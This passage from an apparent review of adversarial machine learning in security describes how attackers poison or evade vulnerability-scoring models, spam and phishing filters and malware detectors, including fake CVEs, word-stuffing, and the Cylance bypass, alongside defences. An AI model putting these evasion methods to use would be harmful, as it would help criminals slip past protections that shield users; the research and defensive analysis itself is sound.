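The copycats wrote posts that made exploited and unexploited flaws look alike. Once the same words appear equally often for both, the detector can't use them to distinguish the two and has to rely on features the attacker cannot change. Precision therefore stayed above the severity-only level even against the strongest attacker. Still, at 20% precision, a team would investigate four false alarms for every real one.

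In February 2015 one website sold 1,000 Twitter accounts for $17 and had about 15,000 in stock, so an attacker could have bought them all for less than $300, though realistic followers and histories would have cost extra. If each account sent only 20 to 50 posts about CVEs, to avoid standing out, together they could send between 300,000 and 750,000. The full copycat's campaign would also have been hard to overlook, because even 300,000 posts is more than all the genuine posts naming a CVE that year.

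The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because each test used half of the flaws, with only about 38 exploited ones, and Symantec's records covered Microsoft and Adobe products much better than others. The simulation also measured damage only to the detector as a whole. An attacker targeting a single flaw would have needed far fewer posts, since half of the flaws had 14 or fewer in the entire year, but Sabottke and colleagues did not test how easily a small campaign could change the detector's answer for one flaw.

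### Partial knowledge and partial control

Two of the 2015 study's authors, Suciu and Dumitraș, returned to that narrower attack with new collaborators. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, argue that researchers too often give their imagined attackers either complete knowledge or an arbitrary amount of ignorance. Their framework describes an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL. Applied to version 3 of EPSS, it gives a fairly precise picture of someone in Ikar's position:

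| Dimension | Question | Outsider facing EPSS version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which inputs does the attacker know? | The developers published the kinds of feature and their sources |
| Algorithm | Does the attacker know how the model learns? | Yes, including its main settings |
| Instances | Which training examples does the attacker have? | Public facts about each CVE, but not the full records of exploitation |
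| Leverage | Which features can the attacker change? | Four of 1,477 directly, with free accounts |

Leverage limits the set of inputs the attacker can produce, written A(x) in the formula for the attacker's problem. Suciu and colleagues point out that features the attacker can't change may cancel the effect of those they can. Their example is an exploit predictor, which draws on several vulnerability databases the attacker doesn't control. Changing one feature can also change another. For example, posting tweets to shift the frequency of certain words also raises the number of tweets, whether or not that helps the attacker.

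StingRay, an attack by Suciu and colleagues, poisons the training data to change the model's answer for one chosen target, under constraints that a real attacker would face. The attacker cannot choose the labels on the false examples, so an example meant to make a harmless flaw look dangerous must pass through the victim's normal labelling. Each example must resemble genuine ones, and together they must do little damage to the model's other answers. Suciu and colleagues measure that damage by dividing the poisoned model's performance by the clean model's, so a result near 1 means the owner would notice little wrong. Examples prepared on a substitute model must also work on the real one.

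Suciu and colleagues report that StingRay was practical against four applications, but an earlier evasion attack worked less well once they limited the attacker's knowledge and control. *Data-Driven Techniques for Vulnerability Assessments* (Suciu, 2021) later tested attacks on exploit predictors, including both broad attacks on accuracy and StingRay attacks on chosen flaws. The researchers ran all of these experiments on their own models, so the results are evidence about model outputs, not about any organisation's patching.

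### Exploit repositories with no exploit

GitHub already contains false data, even without simulated attacks. Staff at VulnCheck, which sells data about exploits and vulnerabilities, examine public exploit code before adding it to the company's database. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they accepted about 51% of GitHub exploit repositories over the past couple of years but only about 45% in 2026 up to mid-August.

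The most common reason for rejection is that a repository holds no exploit code. Some repositories are empty placeholders, some only summarise the flaw, and others check whether a system has the flaw without exploiting it. The second most common reason is fake code produced with AI. Peterson's example is a supposed exploit for a flaw in libssh2, a library for encrypted connections. An attacker can reach the flaw only through a particular form of encryption, but the code used no encryption.

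The 55% of repositories that VulnCheck rejected include some that aren't forgeries, such as legitimate checking scripts and forks that duplicate other repositories. Akhoundali and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 200 GitHub repositories and put the noise at 1%, but they counted a repository as valid if it concerned the right flaw, even if it had no working code. Both results can be right, because nearly all of these repositories are about the flaw they name, but fewer than half contain an exploit that VulnCheck would use.

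Constant background noise is a limited problem for a model such as EPSS, because a model trained on data in which many repositories are empty gives less weight to a repository as evidence. If the share of fakes rises after training, the model gives repositories too much weight. A fall in VulnCheck's acceptance rate from 51% to 45% is a modest change of this kind.

Peterson says that a flaw with public attention and a working exploit almost always attracts AI-generated imitations. These don't change a feature that records only whether an exploit exists, because a real one already does. They could inflate a feature that counts stars or repositories, but Peterson finds that most AI fakes attract few stars. The bigger risk may be in commercial products, many of which, Peterson says, import GitHub exploits wholesale without validating them. VulnCheck has an interest in that comparison because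 its business depends on customers wanting validated data.

### Fifty-four invented flaws

An empty repository adds false evidence about a real flaw, but in late July 2026 somebody put invented flaws into the CVE catalogue itself. A new GitHub repository published 55 advisories, many of them about SQLite, a database engine that programmers build into other software. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), an investigation by the software security company JFrog, concludes that 54 were fabricated and one described a real bug with unverified details.

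Berger describes the tests for six of the SQLite entries. The researchers compared each advisory with the source code of the version it named, compiled official releases in isolated environments, and ran the supplied attack code with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked. One advisory attributed the flaw to a function that SQLite's developers added in 2025, long after the version in question. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that was 2,706 lines long. A third said a later release had fixed a file that the release had not changed.

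The report gives much less detail about the other 49 advisories, but others reached similar conclusions. Hipp (2026), SQLite's lead developer, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that a random sample had turned up no valid ones. Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue and had issued these entries, appeared to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July.

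False entries were accepted because the system relies on trust. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, says that MITRE and most other bodies that issue CVEs for other people's software work on an "honor system". They often lack the money, software or technical details to reproduce a report. Berger adds that anyone can use MITRE's public form and propose a severity score without proving who they are. According to Hipp, MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers about the entries.

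Three of the six entries that JFrog tested had severity scores above 9. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) highlighted a "perfect 10", which the software company Red Hat first gave to one entry and had lowered to 7.6 by the next day.

People assign severity ratings like these using a published formula, so the episode doesn't show that a learned model's output changed. The entries could have received EPSS scores while they were in the catalogue. But even if all 54 had ranked at the top, they would have lowered another flaw's percentile by less than 0.02 points, because the catalogue holds about 318,000 entries. The harm documented in the accounts is the time that Hipp, JFrog and others spent on flaws that didn't exist. Berger warns that companies could also waste effort on patches, but names none that did.

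### Carelessness and intent

None of these 2026 accounts documents a deliberate campaign to steer a vulnerability score. Peterson attributes fake exploits mostly to a desire for attention or money. People want "clout" or a better résumé, try to infect the researchers who run the code, or take cryptocurrency for exploits that don't exist. Peterson also lists spreading disinformation as a motive, but gives no case in which the purpose was to change a score. Ikar's experiment and the 2015 simulation were deliberate, but researchers ran both.

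The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a reviewer who rejects an empty repository rarely learns why someone made it. The SQLite batch named widely used software and claimed high severity, as a serious campaign might. It otherwise looks unlike one, because all the advisories came from one new repository and simple checks against the source code exposed them within days. Someone who wanted to distort patching would do better with a few plausible claims about real flaws that already scored near teams' thresholds. Berger does not establish who wrote the advisories or why.

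The careless cases show that false entries can get into the data. Someone with a motive could use the same public form and free accounts, and would probably take more care over the details.

### What checking costs in time

The most direct defence is to test whether the code works, but defenders have little time. Akhoundali and colleagues found that the median gap between a CVE's publication and the first exploit on GitHub was 6 days in 2023 and 2024 and 1 day in 2025. Interviewed in *What vulnerability prioritization looks like when KEV, EPSS, and CVSS disagree* (Zorz, 2026), Joye Purser of the data-security vendor Cohesity suggests a target of 24 to 72 hours for fixing critical flaws under known attack on internet-facing systems. A day-long review would take between a third and all of that time.

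Reviewing everything also takes a lot of work. VulnCheck's team had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, or nearly 80 a day. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database used to examine incoming CVEs by hand, and 28,394 were waiting for analysis when Akhoundali and colleagues collected their data in February. Reviewers could have caught the SQLite advisories with less work by checking whether the named function exists in the named version, or whether the cited line is past the end of the file. A program could do this quickly for open-source software. It would catch careless fakes, but not those by a forger who had read the source code first.

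Another option is to give more weight to people with a good record. Sabottke and colleagues ranked Twitter users by how often they posted about flaws that attackers exploited, and how many of those flaws they covered. Restricting the detector to the most informative fifth of users didn't reduce its performance. Dumitraș, who co-wrote the study, puts this group at 4,335 users in *Predicting Vulnerability Exploits With Twitter Analytics* and says that defending against the full copycat would require such a list. The result may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers appear to have ranked users on the same year of posts that they used for testing.

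Relying on trusted users causes delay because a record takes time to build. The first person to report an attack may be a victim who has never posted about security before, and a filter based on the list would ignore that post until a trusted user repeated it. An attacker could also hijack a trusted account, as Sabottke and colleagues warn, and each account is more valuable to an attacker when the list is short. Popularity is a poor substitute for a record, because a new account can buy fake stars to look as if it has one.

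Defenders can also limit how much any one source may change a score. Counting each user once is simple and takes almost no time, but it does little against someone with thousands of accounts. A stricter rule could cap each kind of evidence, so that no source added more than 1 to a flaw's log-odds. A flaw with a 1% chance of exploitation would then need evidence from three sources to pass 8.8%, one of the thresholds that the EPSS developers examined. A forger would have to fake all three, but a flaw that attackers really were about to exploit would also stay below the threshold until evidence arrived from a third source.

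Waiting for confirmation from another source could take a long time, because the sources overlap so little. Akhoundali and colleagues found 658 CVEs that reached their threshold of 12 GitHub users but appeared in none of the other sources they compared, including exploit toolkits, lists of exploited flaws and EPSS scores of 0.4 or more. A rule requiring such confirmation would have held back all 658. Many of them may never be exploited, so some of that delay would do no harm.

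Stricter entry to the CVE catalogue has a similar drawback, because it can delay or exclude real vulnerabilities. An exploit for CVE-2024-32640 became public on 16 May 2024, and sensors detected attacks the same day, but the CVE was not published until 11 August 2025. EPSS covers only published CVEs, so it could not score the flaw for nearly fifteen months. Rejecting entries in bulk can also remove real ones. If MITRE rejected the entire SQLite batch, it presumably rejected the one genuine bug as well.

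Software makers can become CVE issuers for their own products, which would let them refuse invented reports. Hipp looked at the process and decided against the extra bureaucracy. Becoming an issuer also gives a company power over true reports about its own software. Akhoundali and colleagues describe CVE-2022-38691, a flaw that an outside security firm had analysed. The affected company became an issuer and rejected the entry, which stayed out of the published catalogue until September 2025. The researchers don't suggest that the company was trying to influence a score, but a rejected CVE has no EPSS score, and an outsider with a free account couldn't have brought that about.

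## Spam and phishing filters

Spammers have altered their messages to get past learned filters for more than twenty years, whereas nobody has documented a campaign to steer a vulnerability score. Few learned models have faced attackers motivated by money for so long. The basic attack is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Adding up the evidence word by word

In the mid-2000s the most popular type of spam filter was naive Bayes, according to Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). During training, the program counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. When a new message arrives, it starts from the odds that any message is spam and adjusts them for each word it finds. On the log-odds scale, the adjustments add up:

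$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i} \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

Here x is the message and xᵢ is one of its words. A word that is more common in spam adds a positive number, and a word that is more common in legitimate mail adds a negative one. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent pieces of evidence. Nine words from a paragraph about a family dinner count as nine separate signs that the message is legitimate, even if a spammer pasted in the whole paragraph.

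Suppose a message has log-odds of +4, or a 98% probability of being spam. The spammer adds nine innocent words worth −0.5 each, meaning that each is about 1.6 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The total falls to −0.5, or 38%, so a filter that blocks everything above 50% delivers the message with its sales pitch and link unchanged. A filter that blocks only above 90%, to avoid losing legitimate mail, would deliver the message after four added words, at 88%.

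Each innocent word a spammer adds lowers the score further, so the spammer can keep adding them until the message passes. In EPSS, by contrast, a second empty repository has no further effect on the score. The limits on the spammer's attack are the effort of finding the words and the drawbacks of a longer message.

### The price of innocent words

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own gains and losses. As in the game of Hardt and colleagues, the spammer alters a message only if delivery is worth the changes required. In one test, the spammer gained 20 units for delivery and lost 1 for each added word, so it could add up to 20 words without a net loss. The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam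 messages before the attack and all 481 afterwards.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter to account for this attack. When a message looks legitimate, the filter also checks whether a spammer could have produced it by altering an obvious spam message with the least effort. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, it missed 164, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter. These results assume that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works, except that it checks for such alterations. Lowd and Meek call this assumption unrealistic, and measured how hard it is to find words that make spam look legitimate without a copy of the filter.

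They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. One was naive Bayes. The other was a maximum-entropy filter, which also adds up a weight for each word but sets all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered:

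| How the spammer chooses words | Test messages sent to the filter | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | None | Backfires | Backfires |
| Common English words | None | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in English but rare in spam | None | 112 | 149 |
| The first good words that testing reveals | About 3,100 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| The best words that testing reveals | About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

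Random words backfire because so many spammers had already used them that they had become a sign of spam. For the two methods that use English word lists, the table shows the most effective of four lists, but a spammer who cannot test the filter doesn't know which list that is. For words that are rare in spam, the list from Reuters news articles was the best against naive Bayes (112 words) and the worst against maximum entropy (735 words).

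The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam when nobody was attacking it, but it was much easier to defeat through testing because it gave some words very large weights. A provider that chooses a filter by its accuracy on ordinary mail could therefore end up with the more vulnerable one.

Whether testing is worthwhile depends on how much mail the filter guards. Lowd and Meek note that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if the resulting list gets 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), they prove that a spammer can do fairly well without reconstructing the filter. If the filter adds up yes-or-no features and all changes count equally, a manageable number of tests is enough to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. This holds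 even though determining whether a particular word can ever affect the outcome may be computationally intractable.

### Poisoning SpamBayes

Adding words to a spam message disguises that message but does not change the filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) instead attacked the training of SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads that labels each message as spam, legitimate or "unsure". They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all incoming mail, and that the attacker can write the body of a message but not its technical headers.

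The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. Since the messages are junk, they enter the training data correctly labelled as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and begins to block legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues suggest that a spammer might do this to make the filter so annoying that the victim turns it off.

In the most effective practical version of the attack, each message contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. When 101 of these messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. When the attacker controlled 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined, so an administrator who looked at message size would probably notice.

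In a narrower attack, the adversary tries to hide one expected message from its recipient. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid, and so sends the customer spam that names the rival, its products and its staff. They tested this with 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed that message's label in 60% of cases. This figure is imprecise because there were only 20 target messages.

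They also tried two defences. One trains small test filters with and without each new message to measure the damage it would do, before the real filter learns from it. This caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrower attack, because the damage appears only when the target message arrives later. The other defence moves the thresholds to compensate for the general rise in scores. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure" even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training mail.

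Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes another remedy, from an earlier experiment in which common words made a filter block more legitimate mail. The experimenters proposed treating a word as neutral if an attacker could easily guess that it appears in the user's mail. The remaining words would be harder to exploit, but the filter would lose any useful evidence the common words provided.

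All these experiments used stored mail and filters that the researchers controlled, so they show that poisoning can change a filter's decisions, but not that it has caused a real customer to miss a bid.

### What spammers and phishers do in practice

Real spammers have mostly altered their own messages. By 2006 they were using the formatting code in emails to hide suspicious words from filters, according to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006). Filter developers had hoped that machine learning would end such tricks, but Zdziarski wrote in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008) that it had degenerated into a cat-and-mouse game between them and the spammers.

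Attackers were still adding words to get past filters in 2025. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported that January that more malicious emails contained irrelevant text that the filter reads but the recipient doesn't see. Its follow-up, *Too salty to handle*, describes the practice as widespread. Hiding the text removes one of the main drawbacks of the added-words attack, since a hundred extra words no longer spoil the sales pitch.

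In one of the examples from January 2025, TechRadar's *Hidden text "salting" is letting hackers craft devious email attacks* reports that attackers got an email past Microsoft's Exchange Online Protection by hiding French words in it. Confirming that the French words made the difference would require sending the same email without them. The report doesn't mention any victim who lost money. Still, the attackers were real and the product was in use, so this is better evidence for the strong form of the claim than any simulation.

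Hidden text can also help identify spam. Cisco Talos found it far more often in spam than in legitimate mail, and recommends detecting and removing it before the rest of the filter processes the message. Cisco sells email security, so it has an interest in making the problem seem serious, but the remedy is sensible. In the worked example, removing nine hidden words would return the message's score to +4.

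Attackers use similar tricks on phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues took the pages that a commercial detector couldn't classify confidently in July 2022 and searched for ones an attacker might have altered to evade it. They had to go through 4,600 pages to find 100. The rest were hard to classify because they looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, as when a company had a new logo.

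Most of the 100 pages used simple visual changes. The attackers altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Blurring, cropping and stretching can stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used such methods for decades. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) gives another example from a real phishing page, where the attacker wrote "facebook" in capitals and a different font.

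These 100 pages are evidence of attempts more than of successes, because the detector had referred all of them to human analysts. Analysts would not have reviewed any page that the detector confidently accepted, so the sample would miss a more sophisticated attack that worked perfectly.

### Why cheap tricks prevail

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers probably guess at their changes rather than calculating them from the model's gradients, as researchers often do. They admit that they can't be certain, because they can't tell from a finished page how somebody made it. In their slides from February 2023, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". They searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", though victims may not report such attacks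 or even notice them.

In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited work by Apruzzese and colleagues to say that there were no confirmed cases in network intrusion. It repeated an older finding without a new search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes, test them and keep the best. This method doesn't need gradients, but it does need the detector's output.

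Those answers can be slow and expensive to get. To find out whether the commercial phishing detector had flagged a page, an attacker would have to subscribe to the product, visit the page through it and wait to see whether the page appeared on the company's blocklist. By then the page might already have deceived its victims. An attacker can instead blur a logo in a few minutes and reuse it on the next page.

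Calculating a good change also solves only a small part of the attacker's problem. In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark. He also asked why a defender should prioritize calculated attacks when so many ordinary ones already get through. An attacker can ask the same question, because a more sophisticated method is worth paying for only if it earns more than the cheap one.

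An attacker who fools the filter must still fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed users altered phishing pages and found that added typing errors were much more noticeable than some larger visual changes, such as a new background. An attacker who misspells "password" to hide it from a detector may therefore lose some victims. This is a reason to prefer changes such as hidden text, which affect the filter without changing what the recipient sees.

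### How filters keep up

These attacks look easy partly because experiments usually keep the filter fixed while the attacker adapts. A working filter can change too, which helps explain why email is still usable. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, criticised researchers for treating spam as a static classification problem when the mail that a working filter receives keeps changing.

Retraining the filter makes the innocent words that spammers add count as evidence of spam. Suppose a word appears in 3.3% of legitimate messages and 2% of spam, which makes it worth −0.5. Spammers then add it to so many messages that it appears in 6% of spam. After retraining, the word is worth +0.6. Nine such words would raise the score of the message in the worked example from +4 to +9.4, so adding them would make the message easier to catch.

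Lowd and Meek tested retraining filters on altered messages as a defence. Their query-based attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by the original filters by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining, the amount blocked was within 1.4% of its original level. However, the test favoured the defender because the spammer kept using the same list of 1,000 words, and Lowd and Meek used performance on test data to choose how heavily to weight the new examples. They say they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

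Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer and a filter that kept adapting to each other, and the two never reached a stable state. Once spammers use a word heavily, it becomes a sign of spam, so they drop it. The word then gradually stops being a sign of spam, and they use it again. The filter's performance swung between two levels, but the version that anticipated the spammer did better than ordinary naive Bayes in every round.

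Retraining a filter quickly reduces what a spammer gains from evading it, even if neither side wins for good. A spammer might send 100,000 messages an hour for a day, using a new list of words that raises the share getting through the filter from 1% to 50%. If the provider retrains only at the end of the day, 1.2 million messages get through. If it retrains after two hours and the filter recovers fully, about 122,000 do. The spammer has to recover the cost of finding the words from about a tenth as many deliveries, so some campaigns will no longer be worth running.

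Retraining needs fresh examples, and many come from users who report spam or move legitimate messages out of the spam folder. Recipients supplied the Hotmail labels that Lowd and Meek used, for example. Users make mistakes, and some may mislabel messages on purpose. The SpamBayes attack also exploits regular retraining on new mail. A provider that retrains faster to stop spammers from evading the filter with added words has less time to check whether somebody has poisoned the new examples. It therefore needs safeguards, such as testing each message's effect before training on it or limiting how much any one sender or user can contribute.

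A mail provider can judge a message by its sender's reputation, which doesn't change when the spammer rewords the message. The provider can record how much spam has come from a domain or mail server and how recipients reacted to it. Enough innocent words can still outweigh a bad reputation if the filter only adds it to the message's score, but not if the provider refuses mail from bad senders before reading it. The spammer then has to find a new domain or hijack an account with a good record, and either can take more money or effort than editing a message. Facebook similarly checks for automation and fake accounts before it classifies content.

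When these checks fail independently, the chances of passing them multiply. A message with a 50% chance of passing the content filter and a 10% chance of passing the sender check has a 5% chance of passing both. But a message from a hijacked account may pass the sender check almost every time, which raises its chance of passing both to nearly 50%.

Retraining and user reports work best against bulk spam, because a large campaign produces many examples and needs many deliveries to make money. A fraudster who sends twenty carefully written messages from a hijacked account to a company's finance staff may need only one reply. Those messages may be too few for the filter to learn from, and the first useful report may come from an employee who has already sent the money.

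## Malware detectors

Authors of malicious software, or malware, have less freedom than spammers, who can reword a message freely as long as the recipient still understands the offer. An altered malware file must still run and do its harm, and one wrong change can break it. In the formula for the attacker's problem, the set A(x) therefore contains only working versions of the malware. This favours attacks that add harmless material and leave the working parts alone.

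### How a detector scores a file

Antivirus products have traditionally compared files with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. Signatures rarely match new malware. Learned detectors are more likely to catch it because they classify files by more general features. Most of the detectors discussed here are static, meaning they analyze a file without running it.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of 3.2 million files for training and comparing such detectors. It represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers. These record the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, details of its digital signature, the header fields that tell Windows how to load it, and matches for 76 strings or text patterns that may indicate what the program does. Another 88 numbers record errors and warnings from software trying to read the file's structure, since malware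 is often malformed.

Like EPSS, their detector uses boosted decision trees to convert the list into a score. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malware in a test set of files that first appeared up to 12 weeks after the training period. That false-alarm rate is high in practice. It would produce 50 false alarms on a computer with 5,000 harmless programs, and Joyce and colleagues note that many uses need a rate below 0.1%. Signs that a file is harmless help a detector avoid false alarms, but attackers can easily copy many of them.

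### Changing a real program

Researchers can attack a detector on paper by changing the list of numbers until the score falls. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish this "feature-space" attack from a "problem-space" attack, which changes an actual program. The attacker in the second case needs a change T such that

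$$f(\varphi(T(z))) < t \quad \text{and} \quad T(z) \text{ still does what } z \text{ did}$$

Here z is the original malware, φ is the step that measures its features, f is the model and t is the threshold for an alarm. An attacker with a copy of f can calculate which features would bring the score below t. But the attacker can't reverse φ to turn those features into a program, and there may be no working program that has them. For example, the calculated features might require removing the encryption from ransomware, a type of malware that encrypts files and demands payment.

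The attacker therefore has to search among changes to the program itself. Code copied from a harmless app to add one useful feature also adds others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call "side-effect features", and some of these may raise the score.

They set four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically, and the program must keep its function. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests. The result must also look plausible to a human analyst, and it must survive any cleaning the defender does before the model scores the file. An earlier attack on Android malware failed the last condition. It only added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares the permissions it wants, and a defender can find and discard permissions that the app never uses.

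To meet all four conditions, Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that transplants working code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they tested it against DREBIN, a well-known research detector that adds up a weight for each feature of an app, and a version of DREBIN that other researchers had hardened against evasion. The attack evaded both, and producing each altered app took a few minutes of computing on average.

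So an attacker who has a copy of the model can evade it without much effort, even though the program must keep working. But both targets were research models, so the experiment doesn't show that the altered apps would have evaded a commercial product or passed an app store's review.

### The Cylance case

In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (July 2019), researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber studied CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product then owned by BlackBerry that relied heavily on a learned model. The product ran on the customer's own computer, so the researchers could take its model apart. It used about 7,000 features and scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless).

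Many of the features depended on pieces of text inside the file. The product also had a short list of exceptions that could override the model for certain kinds of program, including a popular video game. The researchers guessed that the vendor had later retrained the model to accept the game, and that the model might now treat the game's text as strong evidence of harmlessness. They added some of that text to malware without removing any of the original code, and the evidence of harmlessness outweighed the evidence from the code.

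This works on the same principle as adding innocent words to spam. Text that a program never uses doesn't affect what the program does, so the altered malware still worked, even though the need to keep it working is supposed to make malware harder to alter.

The score of one password-stealing tool went from −852 to +999. Skylight Cyber reports that the method worked on all ten programs on a list of the most common malware for May 2019. In a larger sample of 384 malicious files, the product's model labelled 340 (88.54%) as harmless. The researchers also ran some altered files on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing stopped the files from running, so the method changed the product's decision as well as the model's score, at least for those files. Skylight Cyber reports no attack on a real victim.

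BlackBerry (2019) replied that this was "not a universal bypass" but a way past one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". It added controls to detect tampering with features, adjusted the model to notice when some features had a disproportionate influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The attack succeeded 50% of the time in the vendor's own tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates reports of software flaws. The difference between 50% and 89% matters little to an attacker with a copy of the product, who can check which altered files pass and use only those.

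It is less clear how well the repair worked. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the updated product had detected every variant of common malware that SE Labs, a testing company, had altered with the original technique and others. BlackBerry requested the test, and the announcement doesn't give the number of files. The same month, Skylight Cyber wrote that the attack still worked on the home edition and that the company had not been able to check the business edition.

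The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published text from working, but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still fool the detector by tampering with the remaining features. It reasoned by analogy with neural networks that recognise faces and road scenes, which researchers had fooled many times. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits such attacks. The analogy is weaker than it sounds because attackers must keep an altered program working, a constraint that doesn't apply to images.

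### Attacks on other detectors

Skylight Cyber believed that the same process would work on other products that rely purely on learned models, but it tested only Cylance. The game's text worked because of how Cylance had trained its model, so there is little reason to expect the same text to work against another vendor's product. The method of finding features that a model weighs too heavily as signs that a file is harmless is more likely to work on other products.

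Other deployed detectors have had the same weakness. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, cite an attack that evaded the phishing-page classifier then in Chrome by inserting features typical of harmless pages, and another on PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDFs, in which added content lowered scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, describe the PDFrate result as a fall in the detection rate from 100% to 33%. These are different findings, because a median score of 33% means that half the files scored 33% or lower, while the number that escaped detection depends on the threshold.

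Herzog and colleagues ran a much larger test of added content. They used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, trained detectors on apps from 2021 and measured the results over 30 months from July 2022. Their simulated attackers could add up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps to each piece of malware. The table gives the average share of previously detected malware that escaped ordinary detectors:

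| What the attacker knows | How the attacker chooses fragments | Malware that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the detector raises an alarm | At random from all fragments | 62.3% |
| Also which features the detector uses | At random from fragments that add a feature | 82.8% |
| Also the score | A search guided by the score | 61.3% |
| Also the score | At random, keeping those that lower the score | 89.5% |
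| The whole model | The most effective fragment at each step | 96.4% |

The first row is the most relevant to an outsider. Random additions defeated ordinary detectors more than half the time, even though the attacker knew nothing about how they worked. The attacker did need to see the detector's output after each addition to know when to stop.

These figures are probably close to a worst case. Herzog and colleagues describe 100 fragments as a high-dose stress test. They calculated the effects from stored measurements of each fragment instead of rebuilding and running every altered app. An app with 100 foreign code fragments might also look odd to an analyst.

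Retraining helped some detectors much more than others. In one version of the test, a simulated analyst labelled 400 apps for the monthly updates, with altered malware replacing the originals. These updates reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 100% to 26% against DRMD, a neural-network detector, but left it at 100% against DREBIN.

### Malware that every scanner missed

Experiments with simulated attackers don't show how often real malware gets past real products, but EMBER2024 offers some evidence. Joyce and colleagues took its files from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. Their "challenge" set contains 6,315 files that no product flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged when VirusTotal rescanned them 30 or more days later.

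Joyce and colleagues then tested their own detector on these files. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.9971 on the ordinary test set and 0.5722 when the challenge files replaced the malware in that set. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because this measure depends on how common malware is in the test. Malware made up half of the ordinary test set but only 2% of the challenge test, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.50 on the first and 0.02 on the second.

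The area under the ROC curve, another of their measures, avoids this problem. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It was 99.7% on the ordinary test set and 95.4% on the challenge set, so the detector ranked a pair wrongly about 15 times as often when the malware came from the challenge set.

Novelty alone doesn't seem to explain why the challenge set is difficult. Joyce and colleagues also tested 2,709 malicious files from families absent from the training data, alongside the same harmless files. The precision-recall figure was 0.8992, far higher than on the challenge set, even though malware was rarer in this test.

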